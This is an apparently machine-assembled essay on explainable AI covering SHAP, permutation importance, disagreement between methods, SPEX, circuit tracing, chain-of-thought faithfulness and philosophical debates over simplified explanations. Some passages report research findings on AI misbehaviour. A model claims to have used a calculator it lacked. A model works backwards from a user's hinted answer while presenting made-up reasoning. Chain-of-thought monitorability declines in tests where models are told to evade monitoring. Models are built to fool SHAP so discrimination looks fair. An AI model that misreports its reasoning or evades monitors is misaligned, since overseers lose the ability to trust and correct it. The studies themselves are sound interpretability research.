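Chen and colleagues' first experiment used a logistic regression to predict default on a large set of loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then set the top features to their averages one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, as they more or less acknowledge, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly how much the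 output changes when the feature is set to its average. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that there is no such guarantee for nonlinear models. Real applicants also cannot always change one feature and keep the rest fixed.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that drops most features and tends to keep only a few from any correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated gene still received credit in the observational scores.

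But an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with interventional scores. It took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. At least in this experiment, then, choosing a better model achieved what "true to the data" scores were supposed to achieve. Chen and colleagues think the choice between the two kinds of score depends on what the scores are for, and Hancox-Li and Kumar think it also involves values.

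### The costs of each choice

Kumar and colleagues are more concerned about this decision, which they call a catch-22. The observational option requires the analyst to estimate how the features depend on each other for every possible group of known features, which adds a good deal of modelling to the explanation.

It also makes the scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. Suppose the output is A × B, where A and B are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average is 0. Neither value is informative alone, so the feature that comes second gets the whole point, and each ends up with ½. Now add C, an exact copy of B. A gets the point whenever it is not first, which is in four of the six orders. Its score rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. A now looks twice as important as B and C combined, although the outputs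 have not changed. Kumar and colleagues prove the general version and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ only because one included a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

One proposed fix is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x1 causes x2 in the earlier example, x1 gets the full point. If x2 causes x1, x2 gets it, even though the model ignores x2. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on what the analyst already believes about causes.

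The interventional choice avoids these problems, but it runs the model on impossible cases like the 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. A developer can also manipulate these outputs deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against a protected group on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

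Permutation importance has the same weakness. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records gender makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. To test the effect, they simulated data from a known formula with ten features. The first five had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. Linear models, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks all ranked the features correctly when the features were independent. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear models still ranked everything correctly, but the forests and networks put the correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above the ninth.

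Scores can differ because of how a flexible model behaves where it has no data. Shuffling creates some cases that combine a high value of the first feature with a low value of the second. No training case has that combination, so the trees in a forest base their predictions on cases that are high on both features or low on both. The predictions become much worse, and the permutation method counts the extra error as importance. The score accurately reflects the forest's errors on the shuffled cases, but it is a poor guide to what the forest does with real people.

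Hooker and Mentch recommend training a new model without the feature, or shuffling it only in ways that respect its correlation with the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to SHAP and improves on the second remedy. An earlier version of that remedy predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, but it can still create cases outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to its position on a bell curve, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the shuffled cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between features takes a form called a Gaussian copula.

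These remedies change what the number means. When x1 and x2 are always equal, a new model trained without x1 loses no accuracy because it can use x2, and vice versa. Both features would get an importance of zero. This correctly measures the information each feature adds to the other, but a reader who concluded that neither feature matters would be wrong.

In lending, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) takes a more modest approach by replacing related fields together, so that a card balance, its limit and the ratio between them always come from the same person. Each block of related fields gets one Shapley value. Combinations across blocks can still be implausible, and a block's score does not show whether the applicant's problem was a high balance or a low limit.

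### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave a feature opposite signs. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

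Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement ranged from strong between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), to almost none between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels (0.001). The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

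In the tabular results, however, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. The first pair measures slopes, while the second measures something closer to contributions. A feature's slope and contribution differ even in the lender's simple formula, where income has a slope of 0.5 but contributes nothing for an applicant with an average income, and both numbers are right.

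More recent experiments hold more things fixed, which makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement:

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) | Only the random seed, on a diabetes dataset | The same three top features in 77.0% of comparisons (interventional) and 83.9% (observational) |
| *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) | Two ways of estimating the same Shapley values | Often perfect agreement, but different rankings on several tasks |
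| *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) | Exact ages or age bands, with the same classifier | A large change in SHAP scores, with no change in the predicted class, for 45–94% of cases |
| Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* | The model, among models that made the same predictions | A rank correlation of SHAP values below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons |

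The age-band experiment also tested LIME, whose scores for age changed by more than their ordinary run-to-run variation in only two of six conditions. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs of the same calculation, which made real changes harder to detect, so this result does not show that LIME is robust.

### When disagreement is an error

In the first two rows of the table, at least one of the answers must be wrong, because each feature in a prediction has only one Shapley value once the model, the baseline and the way of filling in features are fixed. The analyst can detect this kind of error by repeating the calculation with new random seeds, and can usually reduce it by taking more samples.

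The other two rows are different because SHAP may be explaining different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* proves that, for Kernel SHAP, using age bands is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age against a baseline of rounded ages, so the scores change because the comparison has changed. Thackshanaramana compares models that reach the same yes-or-no decision, but such models can still weigh the evidence differently. One might rely on a defendant's prior convictions and the other on age, and SHAP may be describing both correctly.

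Sarpong and Commey propose that in such cases, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a way of filling in features and the other settings that define the scores. Otherwise the disagreement reflects the settings. This rule seems right, but it helps the analyst more than the applicant, who receives one list of scores and cannot tell which settings produced it. A lender that would rather report a zero for race can do so without reporting any incorrect numbers by choosing the interventional scores.

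Researchers have many tests of how well an explanation fits the model, a property they call faithfulness, but the results of these tests conflict too. Suppose a model awards 0.6 points to anyone with a steady job or a guarantor and 0.4 points for savings. An applicant with all three scores 1, and we want the single feature that best explains that score. One common test keeps only the chosen feature and measures how much of the score remains. The job does better than savings on this test, because it preserves 0.6 points rather than 0.4. Another test deletes the chosen feature and measures how much of the score disappears. Savings do better on this one, because deleting them removes 0.4 points, while deleting the job removes nothing if the guarantor remains.

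Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests and a third popular one can each reverse the others' rankings. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which comparisons should count, and that the reasons for choosing a test must come partly from the setting where people use the explanation. They examine the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the rejection. The form and legal purpose of these notices justify some features of one bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons, but not others.

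## Do input scores show how a language model reasons?

The lender's model takes the same features for every applicant, but a language model takes text of any length, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature. The language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but an analyst can also score whole words, sentences or documents. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) scored the words of film reviews and the sentences of encyclopaedia articles. Larger features make the explanation shorter, but a high score for a document doesn't show which sentence in it mattered.

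It is also hard to take a feature out of a text without changing the meaning of the rest. The usual method is to replace the feature with a blank marker and run the model again. Kang and colleagues use the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Blanking out "never" is meant only to remove information, but it leaves "Her acting … fails to impress", which has the opposite meaning and turns a sentiment model's output from positive to negative.

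Long answers cause a different problem, because a score needs a single number to explain. Kang and colleagues follow a common practice: they keep the original answer and measure how probable it remains when parts of the prompt are blank. If the answer consists of tokens t₁ to tₘ, the number is

v(S) = (1/m) × Σ log p(tⱼ | the parts of the prompt in S, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Scoring a prompt for its effect on one word of the answer can hide influence when the answer has several steps. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin". Blanking out "Dallas" in the prompt makes the start of this answer much less probable. But "Austin" can stay probable, because the calculation keeps the earlier part of the answer, which includes "Texas". An analyst who scored the prompt only for its effect on "Austin" could find that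 "Dallas" hardly mattered.

### "Not good"

Even a two-word text can produce a misleading score. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for no words, +1 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone and −1 for "not good". Adding "good" first raises the output by 1, while adding it second lowers the output by 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0. Adding "not" first changes nothing, while adding it second lowers the output by 2, so its value is −1.

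Deleting "good" changes the output from −1 to 0, and "not" has no effect without "good". The scores satisfy completeness, but a reader could easily conclude from them that "good" had nothing to do with the result. Scoring the pair of words as well solves this problem. With +1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair, adding the scores of whatever is present gives all four outputs exactly.

However, these scores don't show how the model arrived at −1. One model might rate "good" as positive and then reverse the rating because of "not". Another might have memorised "not good" as a single negative expression. If both give the same four outputs, any method that uses only those outputs must give both models the same scores for words and combinations. Running the models on "not terrible" could distinguish them, since the first would reverse that rating too, but the analyst would have to suspect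 the difference before thinking of this test.

### Scoring combinations in real prompts

Kang and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs when random parts of the text are blank:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the average output)

A perfect explanation gets 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average every time gets 0. "Not good" shows what single-word scores can achieve on this measure:

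| Words present | Output | Predicted from Shapley values | Best prediction from single-word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| "good" | +1 | 0 | ½ |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| R² | | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding a score for the pair raises R² to 1. Real texts show a similar gap. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note that SHAP's R² can be negative in such tests. Shapley values are meant to divide one output among the inputs, so this criticism is fair only if people use them to predict other outputs.

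The combinations that matter are hard to find. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million groups of five, and earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 features. SPEX assumes that very few groups have much effect. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to blank out. Such codes let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal, and here the message is the list of groups that matter. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features.

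Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. On long texts, its predictions were up to 20% better than those of single-feature methods. For one of the question sets, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one 128-sentence example, the group that SPEX ranked highest contained the same three sentences people had marked.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of features matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. When they removed one feature from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time, on average. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on texts with parts blanked out, then extracts the interactions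 from the trees. Across four datasets, it was roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than a Lasso that scored each feature separately.

An explanation can be accurate on this test and still be hard to use. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 scores to keep full accuracy on reviews and image captions, which is a lot to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as easy to transfer to other models but notes that researchers have tried it on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human markings, because people marked a plain set of items while SPEX outputs logical combinations.

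In one variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. But GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX, which scores interactions between inputs, found that both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. Butler and colleagues say their method answers the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" Finding out how the model computes with those inputs requires separate work.

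### Tracing the steps inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that takes on that job, by studying a model's internal activity. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for part of a language model. It consists of millions of units, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. (Researchers in this field call the units "features", but they are parts of the model's interior, not inputs.)

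For a given prompt, the method draws an attribution graph, in which arrows lead from the prompt through the active units to the output. An arrow's strength is the first unit's activity times the weight of its connection to the second, much as a contribution in the lender's formula is a weight times a difference. The arithmetic is this simple because the method holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens the model draws on at each point.

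Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated units for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

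Scores for the prompt could not have identified this step, because "Texas" is not in the prompt. The intervention is much stronger evidence than the graph alone because it switched the original model's answer to "Sacramento". The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original.

But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. In a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The graphs make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues interfered with the original and the corrected replacement, the two reacted fairly similarly one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers.

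Fixing the attention patterns leaves out some of the most interesting steps. When Claude picked "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because it had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had singled out 1945. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. People must still group the units by hand and choose names for them, so even a successful trace is partly an interpretation.

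### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike scores or graphs, this text is easy to read. It is "faithful" if the written steps match the steps that produced the answer. This is a different standard from predicting the model's outputs when parts of the prompt are blanked out.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by altering the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others, and on most tasks the larger models' reasoning was less faithful.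 *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that newer models trained specifically to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, though not entirely.

Tests of this kind have the same limitation as input scores. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than how the model works internally. Changing a sentence of the reasoning shows whether that sentence influenced the answer, just as blanking out a word in the prompt shows whether that word did.

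Lindsey and colleagues compared written reasoning with internal traces. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. The model could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, but in one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, although the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

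In another case, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. In its written reasoning, the model presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. According to the trace, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5.

A much simpler test also showed that the hint influenced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model's final answer changed with it every time, whereas in the square-root problem the model kept giving the right answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore find out that a hint is driving the answer, even if the written reasoning conceals it. The trace was needed only to discover the division by 5. Knowing that the hint influenced the answer is probably enough for a user deciding whether to trust the cosine. A developer who wants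 to correct the behaviour needs to know more, but even the trace did not show why the model used the hint at all.

### Late 2026

Written reasoning has become less dependable as a record of what models do. Developers now use the term "monitorability" for how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, from the text it produces. Monitorability differs somewhat from faithfulness, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier findings that reasoning can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that it was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence for this decline came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability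 team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

This makes internal evidence more valuable, but the largest interpretability teams have scaled back their hopes of fully explaining how models work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that their Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes.

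Some newer tools look for concepts inside the model without reconstructing every step. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses, though they describe the work as preliminary. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. These translations are easier to read than a graph, but they are also model outputs, so researchers need to check them against interventions like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento".

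All of these internal methods require access to the model's interior. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for popular models whose weights are public, but people who can reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't use any of these methods. They can still change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, and SPEX can do this systematically if the interface gives the probabilities of the model's answers.

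## Can an explanation that simplifies the model still give understanding?

LIME replaces a complicated model with a short weighted sum, and an attribution graph describes a replacement network instead of the original. Critics think such simplifications cannot explain anything, but defenders reply that physicists and biologists simplify just as drastically and still learn from the result.

### Must explanations be wrong?

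Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, it could replace the black box. An explanation model that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

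An analyst can deal with part of this problem by running both the black box and the explanation model on the case in question and discarding the explanation if the outputs differ. Rudin's more serious worry is that the outputs can agree for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has seen. An explanation model could therefore reproduce the predictions by using race, even if the black box never does. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. She would rather call explanation models "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

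Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the picture mattered, but not how the network used them.

However, an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Suppose the explanation is that missed payments lowered the applicant's credit score by 20 points compared with the average applicant. That statement is exactly true of the lender's model, though much shorter than the model. Rudin's argument counts against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but not against a single correct statement about it.

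LIME chooses the weighted sum that best fits the model's outputs near the case, and a non-zero SHAP value can prove, under the conditions given earlier, that the model uses a feature. Some recent versions of the objection therefore go too far. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes the mechanism that produces these explanations as having "no formal connection to the original model". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), setting out the case against them, attributes any match with the black box's reasoning to chance.

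Rudin proposes using models that people can read. One example is a list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful features. Lenders have this kind of data, so they have good reason to try a simple model first. Fleisher (2022) agrees in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that developers should prefer readable models where they are just as accurate. But black boxes seem more accurate for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where the choice is between a simplified explanation and none.

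### Falsehoods that help and falsehoods that don't

An idealization is a deliberate distortion in a scientific model, meant to aid understanding or calculation. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) compares an idealization that works with one that failed.

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas:

PV = nRT

where R is a constant. Physicists can derive it by assuming that the molecules never interact, which is false. They can also drop the assumption and add corrections:

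PV ÷ nRT = 1 + B × (n ÷ V) + C × (n ÷ V)² + …

B and C depend on the temperature and reflect interactions between molecules in pairs and in threes, respectively. In a thin gas n ÷ V is small, so the corrections nearly vanish. The false assumption is useful because it helps a physicist see that interactions hardly affect the pressure under these conditions. At high pressure they do affect it, so physicists use other equations.

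The failed idealization comes from a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the 5 km limit was dropped. People were using the model to divide pollution among its sources, and the limit changed that division. This is an uncomfortable precedent for feature importance, which also divides a total among sources.

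The philosopher of science Michael Strevens's minimalist account separates the two cases. It holds that an explanation should isolate the difference-makers, the factors that the outcome depended on, and may distort only the rest. To find them, one removes factors from a full causal account as long as what remains still entails the outcome. This test removes molecular interactions from an explanation of a thin gas, but it can't remove the distance that road nitrogen travels from an account of who caused the pollution. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* calls this the standard view and quotes Strevens's description of the distorted factors as "explanatory irrelevancies".

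Philosophers disagree about how far the approach extends. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* objects that many of the best scientific models can't be split into accurate parts that explain and false parts that do no harm. Even the gas law is contested, as Doyle, Egan and colleagues observe, because philosophers who disagree about whether understanding requires truth all cite it as support. Philosophers also dispute whether scientists must be able to remove a distortion, as they can with the gas law, before they are justified in using it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the usual account of how distortions are removed is itself too idealized, and that physicists can justify their models without reversing every distortion.

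### Fleisher's defence of LIME

Fleisher reconstructs the critics' argument in three steps:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A model with both of these properties probably gives no significant understanding of the black box.

He accepts steps 1 and 2. He rejects step 3 because the gas law also misdescribes how gases work and makes inaccurate predictions, yet students understand gases better after learning it.

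This reply relies on Fleisher's view that a person understands an outcome if they accept some information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it can have exceptions. Fleisher then argues that LIME has three benefits that philosophers have found in scientific idealizations.

The most obvious way LIME can aid understanding is simplification, since a person could work out its weighted sum with pen and paper. Another is flagging, in which a scientist gives a factor an obviously false value, such as zero, to signal that it doesn't matter. LIME does this when it greys out parts of a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. LIME revealed that the classifier was relying on the snow.

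The remaining benefit Fleisher describes is focusing, which means leaving out factors that do make a difference so that another pattern stands out. For example, vampire bats that have fed will share blood with bats that have not. Biologists explain this with a game-theory model in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are false, and population size and mode of reproduction do affect how traits spread, but without these assumptions the effect of returning favours would be hard to see. LIME similarly ignores the effects of large changes to a feature, because people are usually more interested in small ones.

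According to Sullivan, Fleisher classes feature-importance methods as minimalist idealizations. Simplification and flagging fit that description, but focusing does not, because Strevens allows idealizations to distort only factors that make no difference. Fleisher takes the idea of focusing mainly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who thinks a model can misrepresent factors that do make a difference and still aid understanding.

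Fleisher shows that a simplified explanation can give understanding, but not that any particular one does. He says we should judge explanation models by the usual scientific standards, such as predictive power, and concedes that successful uses may be rare at present. The gas law is safe to use because physicists know at what pressures it breaks down, whereas a LIME user often doesn't know how far from the case being explained the weighted sum stays accurate.

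### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan's SIDEs framework is meant to separate successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. It has four stages, and an explanation method has to meet the standard of each.

Researchers start with the purpose of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help users decide whether to trust a model, but Sullivan points out that patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand, while in other settings people will trust a decision only once they know the reasons for it. The purpose determines which distortions are acceptable. Advice on how to get a different decision can leave out an applicant's race, since the applicant can't change it, but an explanation of the decision must include race if it was the main factor.

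Next, researchers identify the idealization practice, meaning the kind of simplification they are engaged in and what justifies it. Sullivan adopts minimalism as a "working hypothesis" because most of these methods aim to pick out the features that made the difference. Its ideals are simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers. Researchers then need a rule that turns those ideals into a test, and she considers three:

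| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | e(x) = b(x) for every input x |
| Elimination | b(X − Y) = b(X) for every group Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant |
| Probability | the chance that one of the other rules holds is above a threshold t |

Here b is the black box, e is the explanation model and X is the full set of features in the case.

Rudin's example of race and reoffending shows why matching outputs is not enough. An explanation model could satisfy the same-outputs rule by using race, even if the black box ignores race. It would fail the elimination rule, because removing age and criminal history from the black box would change the black box's predictions.

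The elimination rule is hard to apply because its result depends on which values an analyst substitutes for the omitted features, the same choice that makes SHAP scores vary. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 30, and an explanation of the rejected applicant's score of 20 names only missed payments. To test the explanation, an analyst has to replace the applicant's income of 60. Using the average income of 50 lowers the credit score to 15, so the lender still rejects the applicant and the explanation passes. Using an income of 90 raises the credit score to 35, so the lender would approve the applicant and the explanation fails. The analyst also has to decide how small a SHAP score makes a feature irrelevant, because SHAP gives most features some credit.

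Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fall short. They don't satisfy the same-outputs rule because they don't always agree with the black box. She cites an experiment that Lakkaraju and others published in 2019, in which the best method only approached 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower. Some methods could pass the probability rule with a threshold of 80%, but Sullivan thinks even this may be too low for a claim about what caused a decision. She allows that a probable reason might be enough for debugging.

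She knew of no experiment that tested elimination. She infers that the methods don't reliably satisfy it, partly because people can manipulate the scores. But we can't tell from the possibility of manipulation how often the methods fail in ordinary use. LIME is also only supposed to match the model near one case, so the same-outputs rule is a poor test for it.

Better evidence comes from the "not good" example, where SHAP gives "good" a score of zero although removing it changes the output. An explanation that treats "good" as irrelevant therefore fails elimination, even without any manipulation. Researchers could measure how common such failures are. Anchor explanations already include how often the decision stays the same when their rule holds, and the same check would work for the top features in a LIME explanation.

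In the last stage, Sullivan wants researchers to check whether users recognise a simplification's purpose and limits. Physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false, but most people who receive an explanation of an AI decision know little about how the model works, so a simplification that passes the technical tests can still mislead them.

### Does Sullivan's verdict depend on minimalism?

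Sullivan acknowledges that a method can fail by minimalist standards and succeed by others. By Potochnik's standards, imperfect agreement with the black box would not count against LIME if the errors were unrelated to the pattern the user cares about.

The method would still have to get that pattern right. If the user wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail on Fleisher's account as well as on Strevens's, because they did little better than guessing in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. LIME has a better claim to giving understanding, but only on some tabular data.

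Sullivan suggests another option, multiple-model idealization. Chemists use two theories of bonding, valence bond and molecular orbital, even though their assumptions are incompatible, because each captures something the other misses. An engineer could likewise combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and hold each to a less demanding rule. The engineer would then need a way to weigh conflicting results. Sullivan doesn't have one, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed didn't either. Agreement between methods can also be misleading. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, work in much the same way, so they may make the same mistakes. Sullivan also doubts that giving several explanations at once would help people outside engineering teams, because it can confuse them.

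Her verdict therefore depends on minimalism when she treats imperfect agreement or a distorted difference-maker as a failure in itself. But on any of these accounts, someone has to show that the simplification preserves what the user wants to know, and nobody has shown this for most uses of LIME and SHAP.

### Faithful to what?

Another problem is that it can be unclear whether an explanation is meant to describe the model or the world. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, calls this ambiguous fidelity. Chen and colleagues tried to settle the same ambiguity by distinguishing "true to the model" from "true to the data". Hancox-Li, in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, traces other disputes to it, such as whether scores should stay the same when the input changes slightly. Stable scores are desirable for someone looking for real patterns in the world, but an accurate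 description of an erratic model will be erratic too.

Watson also objects that most methods come with no estimate of how often they are wrong, so nobody can put an explanation through a severe test, which is a test the explanation would probably fail if it were false. The explanation cards described earlier partly address this. Watson's other objection is that researchers treat an explanation as a finished product, when people normally explain things to each other through questions and answers.

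Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better methods can't turn a description of the model into a description of the world. Suppose a model predicts a disease very accurately, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on a certain gene. The accuracy check compares the model's predictions with patients' outcomes, and the faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the disease works, so a scientist can't conclude that the gene causes the disease. In a simpler case, a faithful explanation of the clinic's model that subtracts the weight of patients' clothes would mention clothing.

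Oh and Jin apply the argument to both circuit-level traces and importance scores. They accept that either can suggest a hypothesis, as long as scientists bring in other evidence, such as experiments or established theory. Their argument doesn't undermine Fleisher's defence, which concerns explanations of models, but it rules out a common use of SHAP in science.

Even methods that all aim to explain the model rest on different philosophical assumptions about what an explanation is, and Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) sort them by these assumptions in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*. Gradients presuppose a fact about the model that anyone can calculate, while Integrated Gradients can explain an input only relative to a reference point. They call the first "logical positivist" and the second "postmodern", which seems a stretch, but the difference is real. They also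 argue that any explanation simple enough for people to understand will be only approximately correct. They think a complete account would usually be too complicated to understand, even for models that count as interpretable, though Rudin's three-rule list looks like an exception.

### When is an explanation needed at all?

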